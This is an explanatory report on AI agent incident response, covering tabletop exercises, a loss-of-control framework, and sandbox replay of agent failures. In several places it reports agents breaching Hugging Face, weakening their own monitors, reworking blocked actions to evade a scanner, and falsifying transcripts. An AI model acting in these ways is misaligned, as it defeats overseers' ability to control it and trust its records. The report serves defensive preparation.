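Most organisations can't run a four-hour exercise with 50 experts, but In-Q-Tel's role-play takes only 60 minutes. In the scenario Brennen presents, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI. Officials are relying on the tool to judge whether a video is genuine, and the answer has grave geopolitical consequences.

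The scenario has no attacker, which makes it closer to a control incident than the 2024 exercise was. Brennen supports this emphasis with a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, 95% of them unintentional. The incidents came from public media reports between 1988 and 2021, so the sample probably misses attacks that nobody discovered or disclosed, and it predates today's agents. The analysis is still a reason to run some exercises without an attacker.

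The fictional system may also make it easier for people to admit that they wouldn't know what to do, because nobody at the table built it or has to defend it. But their decisions don't bind anyone, so a group that agrees to switch off an imaginary deepfake detector still hasn't decided who may switch off its own payment agent.

An hour-long exercise about a real agent could produce what Brennen calls a short-term containment plan. AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan states what to do with the system in the meantime. Brennen wants every AI system to have one before deployment. The wholesaler's managers would need to work out how to pay suppliers if the agents stay off for three weeks. They might find that they have four clerks who can make the payments, but that two of them are on holiday in August.

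Four of Brennen's nine policy topics also suit a short session because they cover who takes part in a response, who makes decisions during it, who is accountable for it and who revises the procedures later. The procedure for reproducing and verifying an incident requires running the agent, so it does not suit a short session.

Short exercises are also easier to repeat. If five people take turns on call, the wholesaler could run the 02:25 inject with each of them over a month and compare their answers.

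### Scenarios that nobody can stage

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic incident, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access, power or water. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and added that the company doesn't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios report, *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026).

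Accounts of the report differ in emphasis. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* opens with companies working through scenarios in which a rogue AI wrecks critical infrastructure. In the text that Ya Libnan reprinted, the planning is mostly about the political aftermath and focuses on a race to educate members of Congress. The companies expect no regulation to pass now but want to influence which measures politicians turn to after a disaster. The report also mentions "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios", which here probably means talking through them rather than running models.

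So the report is evidence that executives are rehearsing a political crisis, but it contains much less about whether they have rehearsed stopping the agents or helping the victims. A company could handle the political crisis well and these other tasks badly, or the reverse, and it would need different people for each.

Discussion is a reasonable way to prepare for the political part of an incident, because no company can stage a real public backlash. The company can ask a former congressional aide to play a committee chair, which may expose weak answers. The aide's reactions would still be guesses about how politicians would behave after a three-day power outage.

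Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, though the published accounts give no method behind that figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched". An organisation can hold a tabletop without resolving this disagreement, since the discussion takes about as long whether the scenario is likely or not. But time for exercises is limited, and an afternoon spent on a swarm leaves less time for other scenarios, such as an agent that edits bank details.

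Events in which an AI system escapes human control raise a similar difficulty. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a framework for responding to them. It adopts the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher argues that a response plan is useless if regaining control is impossible, and that the only remedy is to make society more resilient beforehand so that the situation can't arise. Governments and companies do need a plan for cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly.

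That plan depends on the kind of event. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against human control. Gruetzemacher proposes responding with increasingly severe measures, which people authorise one step at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An accidental loss of control comes from interactions between systems, for instance when many agents react to each other faster than people can step in. For this, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply.

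The framework also sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The table gives examples of each, and its last column adds an inference for exercise planners that is not part of the framework.

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control | Could anyone rehearse it live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: disruption within one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, checkpoints that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Largely, at one site |
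| 1: substantial limits on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up the national network | Shutting down networks, denying the AI system computing power | In parts, such as whether an order reaches the operators |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Cutting power and industrial production | No |

The wholesaler's overnight incident would not reach this scale. Gruetzemacher uses the term "sub-LOC" (LOC stands for loss of control) for cases in which oversight has weakened but there is still a straightforward way to regain full control. Revoking a credential is a very straightforward way to do so.

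A tabletop exercise can cover the most severe incidents, which are impossible to stage. Staging a real loss of control would require an AI system that the organisers couldn't switch off, which would cause the disaster they were preparing for. Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to affect billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water, and no government would do that for practice. The framework also includes "slow capture", in which institutions come to depend on AI over years and lose the ability to manage without it. That would take too long to stage, but a facilitator can describe the situation in year eight and ask participants to respond.

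Discussion can prepare people for the decisions that such an event would demand. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, a class of containment becomes justified when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the containment would do. Decision-makers would have to estimate both in a hurry. A Class 2 shutdown also requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, which Gruetzemacher doubts anyone could obtain quickly. A facilitator could tell a group of ministers that their advisers are 60% sure the threat is real, that the advisers will know more in six hours, and that waiting may make containment impossible. The ministers could then find out whether they agree on who has the authority to act, and what evidence each of them would want first.

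They might get stuck earlier than that. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and acknowledges that it doesn't explain how responders would tell an accidental loss of control from an adversarial one. The choice between a circuit-breaker and an escalating response depends on that distinction. An exercise that began by announcing "a rogue AI has escaped" would skip this problem, so a better first inject would be a set of conflicting reports from three data centres. Officials from more than one country should take part, because Gruetzemacher expects events involving widely distributed AI systems to cross borders.

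Even here, some parts can be tested. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to fail safe, meaning that a damaged one should disconnect the system by default, and a data centre can check that on its own equipment. The framework also calls for a list of the assumptions on which regaining control depends, such as that people can always shut down large power plants by physical means. Gruetzemacher thinks that collecting the judgements of many experts is probably the best way to compile it. A plant operator can then test an assumption from the list by trying the physical shutdown on a unit that is due for maintenance.

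## Where do tabletop exercises mislead?

In a tabletop exercise, the scenario's author invents the agent's actions, nobody operates the safeguards, and participants only describe what they would do. The exercise misleads participants when they leave thinking they have seen how an agent, a safeguard or a colleague behaves. Researchers haven't established how much this weakens preparation, because most studies of exercises rely on participants' own opinions of them.

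### How the errors arise

Whoever writes a tabletop scenario decides what the agent does. In *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a scenario from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, an AI agent called Harbor answers support tickets for a fictional company that sells booking software to hotels. One morning Harbor starts reading and editing the records of customers not mentioned in the ticket it is handling. The players have to act before they know whether the agent has malfunctioned, a customer has tricked it or an outsider has its key. One ground rule is "The facts are as the facilitator reads them."

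The rule is sensible because a group that disputed every fact would never reach a decision. But if the players ask whether Harbor would carry on after they closed the ticket, the answer can only come from somebody's idea of how agents behave. Suppose the wholesaler's facilitator believes agents give up when they get an error message. In the facilitator's scenario, the payment agent stops as soon as the bank rejects an instruction. The players conclude that a block at the bank is enough, based only on the facilitator's belief, when a real agent might split the payment and try again.

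Participants also say what they intend to do, which may not be what they would do. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) interviewed health workers who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017. One had recently taken part in an exercise, yet panicked for the first couple of minutes before finding an action card and falling "into training mode". Hardly anyone in a tabletop exercise mentions such a delay, but in two minutes the wholesaler's 40 payment agents would make 40 payments.

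Players tend to assume that logs, permissions and stop mechanisms work. The Harbor scenario challenges this assumption well. Under the fictional company's policy, credentials like Harbor's expire every ninety days, but nobody added Harbor's to the list, so it still works. The players learn that a system may not follow the policy written for it, but they would have to check their own systems afterwards to find out whether their agents' credentials have expired.

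An exercise usually starts with someone noticing the incident, which is another assumption. According to TechRadar's contributor, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents committed a breach there, and Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. He adds that agents have weakened their own monitors. If the wholesaler's scenario opens with an alarm at 02:10, the players never consider a case in which no alarm sounds and a packaging firm complains three weeks later.

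People also discuss an incident more slowly than agents act. Skryabina and colleagues describe tabletops as low-pressure sessions that don't follow real time, so a group can spend fifteen minutes on the first minute of an incident. The payment agents would make 300 payments while the players talked, but the facilitator will normally have paused the scenario. SC Media's *Preparing for AI-enabled incidents* warns that many response plans assume there will be time to investigate, verify information and consult the right people. A tabletop gives participants that time, so it's a poor way to discover that a plan needs more time than a real incident would allow.

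Finally, a scenario can't include behaviour that nobody has imagined. Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved*, published in October 2026, describes a small digital agency that has to deal with a crowd of automated AI agents on its clients' websites. Hundreds of agents had already coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face that July. Whether or not that attack inspired the scenario, a facilitator who proposed a crowd of agents a year earlier would probably have struggled to persuade anyone to run the exercise.

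Advice to be realistic can make this worse. Howard Foard, who runs exercises at the consultancy Booz Allen, told Hurley that a scenario should be as realistic as possible because "We're not writing a movie script." That works for ransomware, since investigators have studied many attacks. With agents, an author who cuts whatever sounds implausible may remove an incident that later happens. Automating the writing doesn't solve the problem either. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that used machine learning to build scenarios from published articles about cyber incidents. Such a system can combine old incidents in new ways, but it starts from events that somebody has already reported.

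### What the research shows

Reviews of health exercises have more studies to draw on than reviews of cyber exercises. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) analysed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States, covering tabletops and other kinds of exercise. Participants came away knowing more about plans and procedures and feeling more competent and confident, and organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies had examined whether the improvements lasted or led to a better response, so the reviewers couldn't tell.

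*Game-based learning* (Angafor, Yevseyeva and He, 2020) concludes that tabletop training improves the awareness, preparation and strategic decision-making of cyber incident response teams. That may be right, but other researchers have found little measurement to support such a claim. Vykopal and colleagues searched the computing and engineering literature and judged 14 of 140 candidate papers relevant, only two of which Angafor and colleagues had also covered. Three of the 14 dealt with assessing the people involved, and six dealt with evaluating the exercise. None of those six reported using a specific research method.

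One of the 14 papers proposes measuring performance by having observers rate trainees' actions for timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. Software then turns the ratings into a score. This is better than asking people whether they enjoyed the exercise, but if the trainees only talked, the observers would still be rating a conversation.

The Manchester study is more informative because a real emergency came within about two months of two exercises. On 22 March 2017, Exercise Elsa brought together 108 health workers for a one-day tabletop involving about 400 simulated casualties. In Exercise Socrates a week later, staff distributed and treated 187 simulated casualties in real time. Both exercises used a new plan for sharing patients among hospitals. The Manchester bombing on 22 May killed 22 people and left 116 needing hospital treatment.

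Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. Those who had taken part in an exercise rated their training more highly than the others did (a mean of 3.61 against 3.06). However, the two groups rated their performance during the response almost the same (4.06 against 3.94), and that difference could easily be due to chance. In each group, 79% said they had followed their organisation's plan.

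Participants also reported whether each exercise had made a difference to their ability to respond. For Elsa, the tabletop, 5 of 13 (38%) said it had, compared with 24 of 28 (86%) for Socrates, the real-time exercise. Eight people attended both exercises and so appear in both groups. The gap among them was much smaller, with three crediting Elsa and five crediting Socrates. The exercises also drew different people. Elsa's participants were mostly commanders, while most survey respondents had hands-on roles, for which practising the tasks was probably more useful. The researchers say their sample was too small to compare the two exercises in detail.

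The researchers nevertheless describe their results as "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That is too strong for a survey and 21 interviews in which people judged their own preparation, particularly as three of the five researchers worked for the department that delivered the exercises (though not on the delivery teams). Interviewees' accounts of what they had done are better evidence. One said that the health service would not have used the new plan that night without the confidence it had gained from Socrates. Another described holding operating theatre space for patients with head injuries, as they had learned to do in the exercise. These are still recollections, but they concern particular decisions that an investigator could check against hospital records.

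Real-time practice may have advantages over discussion even without expensive realism. Skryabina and colleagues cite earlier work in which exercises under pressure revealed errors that discussions had missed. Socrates used the Emergo Train System, a low-cost form of simulation. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research on this system in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (2025) and found many of the same learning benefits as in full-scale exercises, with similar time pressure. The wholesaler could probably run a similar exercise cheaply by having the night supervisor work through a printed list of payments against a stopwatch.

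Most other evidence comes from what participants say straight after an exercise. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a 2025 rapid review, covers 15 studies, most of them evaluations of tabletops. One of these studies describes 31 tabletops that the research organisation RAND ran with American health departments, using participants' self-evaluations, evaluation forms, debriefs and after-action reports. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on pandemic tabletops in several countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants agreed they were now better prepared for a future health emergency.

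They may well have been better prepared, but people who have just spent a day preparing for something are likely to feel that way. Feedback forms don't help much either. DomPrep, an emergency preparedness publication, points out that FEMA's sample form collects opinions on eight general statements that aren't tied to the exercise's objectives. In a separate paper, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) developed a better questionnaire for both tabletops and operations-based exercises, and its scales were mostly consistent. But it measures perceptions and satisfaction, so even a perfectly reliable version couldn't show the wholesaler whether its staff would halt the right agents.

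Researchers have good evidence that participants value tabletop exercises, some evidence that the exercises expose gaps in plans, and very little evidence on whether they improve a real response. This doesn't show that tabletops fail. The studies also concern bombings, epidemics and human attackers, so their findings may not carry over to AI agents.

### Can better exercises avoid these errors?

Organisers can take injects from real logs, let a technical expert veto impossible moves, have a language model play the agent, or run the exercise on software that records what people do. The table gives a judgement of how much each change helps.

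| Source of error | Injects from real logs | Expert veto | Model plays the agent | Exercise software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author decides what the agent does | Partly, until the players intervene | Little | Partly, but its instructions matter | Little, since a designer writes the branches |
| Players report intentions | No | No | No | Partly, because they act in a simulation |
| Players assume that controls work | No | Partly, as far as the expert knows | No | No, since simulated tools work as written |
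| Discussion is slower than the agent | Partly, if the injects keep the logged times | No | Partly, if the model doesn't wait for the players | Partly, if the clock keeps running |
| Nobody imagined the behaviour | Only if someone has already recorded it | No | Partly | No |

Real logs let organisers base an exercise on what an agent did instead of guessing what one might do. They have plenty of new material. TechRadar's contributor says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and by his own count the true number is over 80.

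A real log records what the agent did in one sequence of events, so it stops applying once the players do something that nobody did in the original incident. If they revoke the agent's credential, for example, the facilitator has to go back to guessing how the agent would respond. Real logs are therefore best for practising the first decision. They also come from a particular model, harness and task, and an agent that misbehaved in a laboratory's security test may be a poor guide to one that pays invoices.

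An expert with a veto can reject plans that can't work. If a player proposes halting only the agent that is changing bank details, the engineer can point out that all 40 agents share one bank credential. But the expert won't veto a stop command that they wrongly believe works. In one paper that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed, researchers distinguished facilitators' errors of commission from their errors of omission. Letting a broken control pass is an error of omission, and nobody else at the table is likely to notice it. The facilitator can reduce the risk by asking when the expert last tried the command.

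CYGNVS, the incident response company whose advice Hurley reports, suggests adding tool failures and time limits to the scenario. Simulating a tool failure is useful because it makes players think about a backup. However, whoever writes the scenario chooses which tool fails, so the players don't learn which one would fail in a real incident.

Having a language model play the agent could surprise everyone, including the facilitator. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026) mentions a new platform on which AI agents generate injects in response to players' decisions. Its developers had proposed ways to evaluate it but had no results yet. One weakness is that a model describing what a payment agent would do has no invoices to read, no bank connection and no harness. If the facilitator has told it to play an agent that has gone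 wrong, it may describe the kind of behaviour people expect from films.

Organisers could instead give the model the wholesaler's real harness, a copied supplier list and a fake bank, then let it work while the players respond. This would provide much better evidence about the agent, but they would then be running a technical test in a sandbox with a tabletop exercise added.

Exercise software does the most to narrow the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do. Between October 2024 and March 2026, Vykopal and colleagues ran 25 exercises for 743 trainees, mostly university students, on the web-based INJECT Exercise Platform. To block an internet address, trainees type it into a simulated firewall, and the platform records what they did and when. It can release the next inject when a team meets a set condition, called a milestone, so different choices can lead to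 different events.

Some exercises stalled in use because trainees missed an action that the designer had considered obvious, so the next milestone never activated. In an ordinary tabletop, a facilitator might have moved the group along without noticing that the scenario depended on a wrong assumption about people. But the software doesn't correct wrong assumptions about agents or tools. The simulated firewall blocks an address because a designer programmed it to, and a simulated halt button for the payment agents would work for the same reason, whether or not the real one would.

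Recorded times can also mislead. When several teams are waiting for an instructor's response, some wait longer than others, so a slow time may only show that the instructor was busy. Vykopal and colleagues warn that the software's structure can create an "illusion of coverage", in which a facilitator follows the tool and misses what is happening in the room. Fully automated exercises reach the most people, but they lose the guided debrief, where most of the learning happens in the researchers' experience. This evidence comes from trainees' questionnaires and focus groups with eight instructors, so it too is largely participants' opinions.

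### What a very large exercise could find

More people, time and money don't remove these limits, although they let organisers find things that an afternoon's discussion would miss. CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII* (2022) is the public report on a US national exercise that took about fifteen months to plan. In March 2022, more than 2,000 participants from over 100 companies, 33 federal departments and agencies, nine states and several foreign governments responded to simulated cyberattacks. Over three days of live play, organisers sent them more than 2,650 scripted injects. This was a functional exercise, not a tabletop, and the simulated attackers were people using ransomware, not AI agents.

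The exercise showed that private companies made only limited use of the national incident response plan, though in a tabletop many of them would probably have said they would follow it. The companies noted that the plan was older than CISA itself, and participants said it didn't fully explain how CISA and the FBI divide their duties. Many organisations whose office networks and industrial equipment were both under attack handled the two as separate incidents, because their internal procedures treated them separately. Participants often didn't know the details of the wider attack and learned some of them from simulated social media.

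Companies normally work on a problem internally before they bring in federal partners, but the exercise timetable didn't allow time for this. As a result, CISA says that contact between government and the leaders of a council of industry information-sharing groups "could not be fully explored or tested". Real incidents kept some senior leaders away, so their organisations simulated the leaders' decisions or discussed them at another time. The victim organisations had regained control of their systems by the end, but since the attacks were simulated, this is weak evidence that they could have done so in reality.

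CISA based its findings on observations, surveys and debriefs, and all participants vetted the public report before release. The vetting probably caught factual errors, but it wouldn't have caught a mistake that everyone shared, and companies may have preferred milder wording about themselves. Many organisations also helped plan the exercise but dropped out because of operational problems or a lack of resources, and they may have been among the least prepared.

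The scenario's threat was plausible. It included attacks on industrial control systems, and a month after the exercise, US agencies warned of real attackers who could gain full access to certain industrial control devices. But its writers knew a field with a long record of human attacks, whereas someone writing about AI agents in late 2026 has only a few months of well-publicised incidents to learn from.

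## What can replaying an incident in a sandbox show?

Replaying an incident can show whether a new control would have flagged what the agent did, how often the agent would do it again, and what in the situation led to it. Playback, which uses only the recording, can check the control. The other two questions require running the model again, either from a saved step or from the start (a full re-run). People call all three methods "replay", so when a vendor says it replayed an incident before restarting its agents, as the October guidance recommends, the customer should ask which method it used.

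### Playback

Suppose the wholesaler's engineer responds to the split invoice by writing a monitor that raises an alarm when payments to one supplier within an hour exceed $10,000 in total. To play the incident back, the engineer would:

1. retrieve the trajectory, with the time of every tool call, and check it against the bank's own list of payments
2. pass the steps to the monitor one at a time, so that it has only the information it would have had at that moment
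3. note when the alarm goes off and how much money had already left
4. play back trajectories from ordinary days and count the false alarms.

The alarm should go off at the second instalment, which takes the total to $16,000. The monitor could stop the second and third instalments if it checks payments before the harness sends them, but only the third if it reads the log afterwards.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI replayed recorded runs through auto-review, a second model that checks risky tool calls before the harness carries them out. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, according to the company's August technical report. The result is useful, but a monitor that flagged every action would do at least as well on this test, which is why the fourth step matters.

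Playback can't show what the agent would have done after the control blocked it. The recorded agent sent its second instalment and moved on to the third. If the monitor had blocked the second, the agent might have emailed the approver, waited an hour or tried another account, but the recording contains none of these.

Models differ in how they react to being blocked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built for long tasks and used internally. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. When a scanner blocked one of its actions, the model reworked the action to get past it. Replaying only the first attempt would have counted as a success for the scanner and missed the workaround.

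The same limit applies to claims about what people would have done. OpenAI's technical report says that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Even if that is right, it doesn't establish that whoever answered the alert would have stopped the agents.

### Re-running from a saved step

To find out what the agent does after a block, engineers have to run the model. They can save time by starting just before the decision that interests them:

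1. Restore the environment to its state at that step, and give the model everything the agent had been shown by then.
2. Let the agent continue several times with nothing changed, and check that it behaves much as it did in the incident.
3. Restore the same state, add the new control, and let the agent continue several more times.
4. Compare how often each set of runs ends badly.

Replaying an incident in a sandbox from a chosen point shows what the agent tends to do from then on, including after the control has blocked it. It doesn't show how likely the agent was to reach that point, because the engineers set everything that came before it.

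Engineers can easily restore a state incorrectly without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) demonstrated this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using 24 saved states from a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any differences had to come from the restoration. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

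The saved files had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 states matched the original. The final score was the same in every case, so comparing only the results would have missed the problem. Testers should compare restored copies with the original run, because the copies can all share the same mistake.

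If nobody saved the state, engineers can try to rebuild it by repeating the agent's recorded actions up to the step they want. Liu and Lu (2026, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*) tried this with 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the documented settings, the replay matched the original run's printed output, database changes and test results in 42 cases. Resetting the random number generator before every action raised that to 68.

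Most of that gap came from small differences in text about when login tokens expired. When Liu and Lu ignored printed output and compared only the databases and test results, the two methods matched in 66 and 70 runs. So a reconstruction can look more or less faithful depending on what one compares. Ignoring the text is reasonable when the actions are fixed in advance, but a live agent would read it and might respond differently.

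Two reconstructions can pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. In one of the 71 runs, both methods produced the expected output, databases and test result, but different login tokens. When Liu and Lu logged out of the current session, the first token from the run still worked in one reconstruction and failed in the other. For the wholesaler, a similar difference could determine whether the agent's next payment went through.

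### Re-running from the start

For a full re-run, the wholesaler's engineers would restore the mailbox, purchase orders and supplier list to how they were before the agent started work that Friday. They would set the clock to match, connect the harness to a fake bank and give the agent its original instructions. Then they would let it work without interfering, record the result, reset everything and repeat.

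Full re-runs show roughly how often the incident recurs under the rebuilt conditions. They can also reveal problems that the original run didn't have, such as the agent paying an invoice twice instead of splitting one. If the agent behaves well every time, that doesn't prove the incident was a freak event, because the engineers may have left out whatever triggered it, such as an email that someone has since deleted.

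OpenAI did something similar before restoring staff access to its long-task model. It rebuilt a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same action each time, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. So if a run raises no alarm, the safeguards may have missed something or the model may not have tried anything, and somebody has to read the transcript to find out which.

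Long runs will rarely repeat exactly. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, and each has a 0.99 probability of repeating. The probability that all 200 repeat is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of an identical run, each step would need a probability of about 0.9995. Engineers don't usually need an identical run, though. An agent can split the same invoice after reading its emails in a different order, so it makes more sense to count the runs in which it splits the invoice than the runs with matching transcripts.

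### Why the same input can give different output

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

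In practice, a model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports the results of giving one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

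The cause was a combination of rounding and server traffic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The wholesaler's agent could therefore handle the same invoice differently on a busy morning because of other customers' requests.

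Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The routines were slower in a separate test with a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

Later work has reduced the slowdown and found more sources of variation. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, both adopted the approach. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the approach slowed every request on one server even when only one had to be repeatable. Ten ordinary requests ran at a combined 845 tokens per second, and adding one repeatable request cut this to about 415. *Vosti* (2026) found that both programs' repeatable modes still gave mismatches when other conditions varied, including how the server split up long prompts. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues,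 2026) reports a method that takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the two programs' own repeatable modes.

These methods help whoever runs the server, which usually isn't the company that uses the agent. The wholesaler sends its requests to a vendor's shared machines and can't choose how those machines do the calculations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't get exact repetition on the one hosted service they tried. The vendor may also have updated the model since the incident or withdrawn the old version. A re-run would then test a different agent, and a good result might have nothing to do with the wholesaler's new control.

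Small differences between runs add up over a long task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 agent trajectories, one coding agent at temperature zero solved between 18.2% and 21.4% of its tasks across ten runs with the same settings. Someone who ran it once before a change and once after could easily mistake a random three-point difference for an improvement.

Replaying an incident exactly lets an engineer watch the failure again, but it can't show how often an agent splits invoices, because fifty identical runs give no more information about that than one. To estimate the rate, engineers should let the agent's output vary as it does in normal use.

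### What to preserve

Repairs made after an incident can destroy what a replay needs, so the wholesaler should copy the following before anyone corrects a supplier record or updates the harness.

| What to keep | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The vendor may change the model without changing its name |
| Settings | Temperature, output limits and any random seed affect what the model writes |
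| Prompts | The model responds to its standing instructions, tool descriptions and message history as well as the invoice |
| Harness code and configuration | The $10,000 limit is in the harness, as are any retries |
| Tool requests and responses, in order | They can stand in for the bank and other outside services |
| Environment state | This covers emails, purchase orders and supplier records, but also login sessions and the position of random number generators |
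| Clock | An invoice may be overdue on Friday but not on Thursday, and logins expire |
| Logs | They allow someone to check the trajectory against other evidence |

SymTrace, a recording tool described in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), collects much of this automatically for systems with several agents. It logs each model request and reply, each tool call and result, and their order, then packages them with the task and the configuration. The order matters for the wholesaler's 40 agents because they share a supplier list, so one agent's edit can become another's input. The vendor will hold some of the items in the table, so the wholesaler can't copy those itself.

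At least one copy of the logs should be stored somewhere the agent can't write to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents behind the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Replaying a falsified transcript would test the monitor on actions the agent never took.

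Privacy complicates recording an agent's work for replay, since a full record of a payment agent contains suppliers' bank details. Engineers can remove sensitive values as they record, but this may also remove the cause of the incident. If the agent misread an account number because of its unusual format, a record with every account number blanked out won't reproduce the mistake. Replacing each number with an invented one in the same format would be safer, although engineers should also keep the original record in secure storage.

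### Replacing the bank

A sandboxed agent must not send real payments, so the sandbox has to simulate the bank. The simplest way is to replay the bank's recorded responses. When the agent requests the account balance, the sandbox returns the balance from that Friday. This is completely realistic as long as the agent makes the same requests in the same order as it did in the incident.

Replaying recorded responses stops working when the agent does something new. If the agent requests a single payment of $24,000 this time, the recording contains no response to that request. Returning the nearest recorded response, "payment of $8,000 accepted", would be worse than returning none, because the agent would then be reacting to a result that doesn't match its request. A well-designed replay stops here and reports that the agent has departed from the recording.

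To continue the replay, engineers need a simulated bank that keeps its own balances and can accept or refuse any payment. This takes longer to build and, like the simulated tools in exercise software, will contain any mistakes its builders made about how the real bank works. An odd response may also reveal to the agent that it is in a test. The engineers can reduce these errors by first sending the simulated bank the recorded requests and checking that its answers match the recorded ones.

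A third option is to predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step in a failed run and reruns the later steps if software exists to execute them. Otherwise, it predicts the outcome. A prediction may suggest what to investigate, but it's weak evidence that a control works, since nothing has run.

Whichever substitute they choose, engineers should test whether the sandbox can reach the real bank instead of assuming that it can't.

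### Testing a fix against a recorded incident

Recorded responses work particularly well for testing a change to a single tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a system that records every point at which an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses between paths. Engineers can then serve some of these points from the record and run the others live with new code, a method the paper calls cut-point replay. At the wholesaler, the replay would repeat the model's Friday request for the second $8,000 payment exactly, and the engineer's new payment tool would either allow or block it.

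Chawla and Koul tested the system on six incidents, each a model call followed by a tool call and another model call. In one, the agent sent a payout to an account that someone had substituted. In another, a request to sell about $1,000 of shares became an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the test failed when the tool had no safeguard, passed when it had one, and still passed after harmless edits to the code. A comparison method that used the recorded result for every call failed all three versions of the code, because it never ran the tool and so always returned the recorded bad result.

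They then made 192 small alterations to the safeguards, such as changing "greater than" to "less than", to see whether the tests would detect them. Cut-point replay detected 51, including every alteration that let the recorded action through, and the comparison method detected none. Of the 141 that cut-point replay missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. The other 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action.

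A test based on one incident can miss other failures. A safeguard can pass because it blocks the three payments of $8,000 in the recorded incident, even if a typing error would let it allow four of $6,000. The wholesaler should test some invented cases as well as the recorded one.

The evidence is also limited because Chawla and Koul created the six incidents themselves and used simulated model calls, rather than testing the system with a model whose output varies. To catch departures from the record, the system stops the replay with an error if the agent calls a recorded tool more or fewer times than before. This check is sensible, but it can miss a change in the order of calls if the number of calls stays the same.

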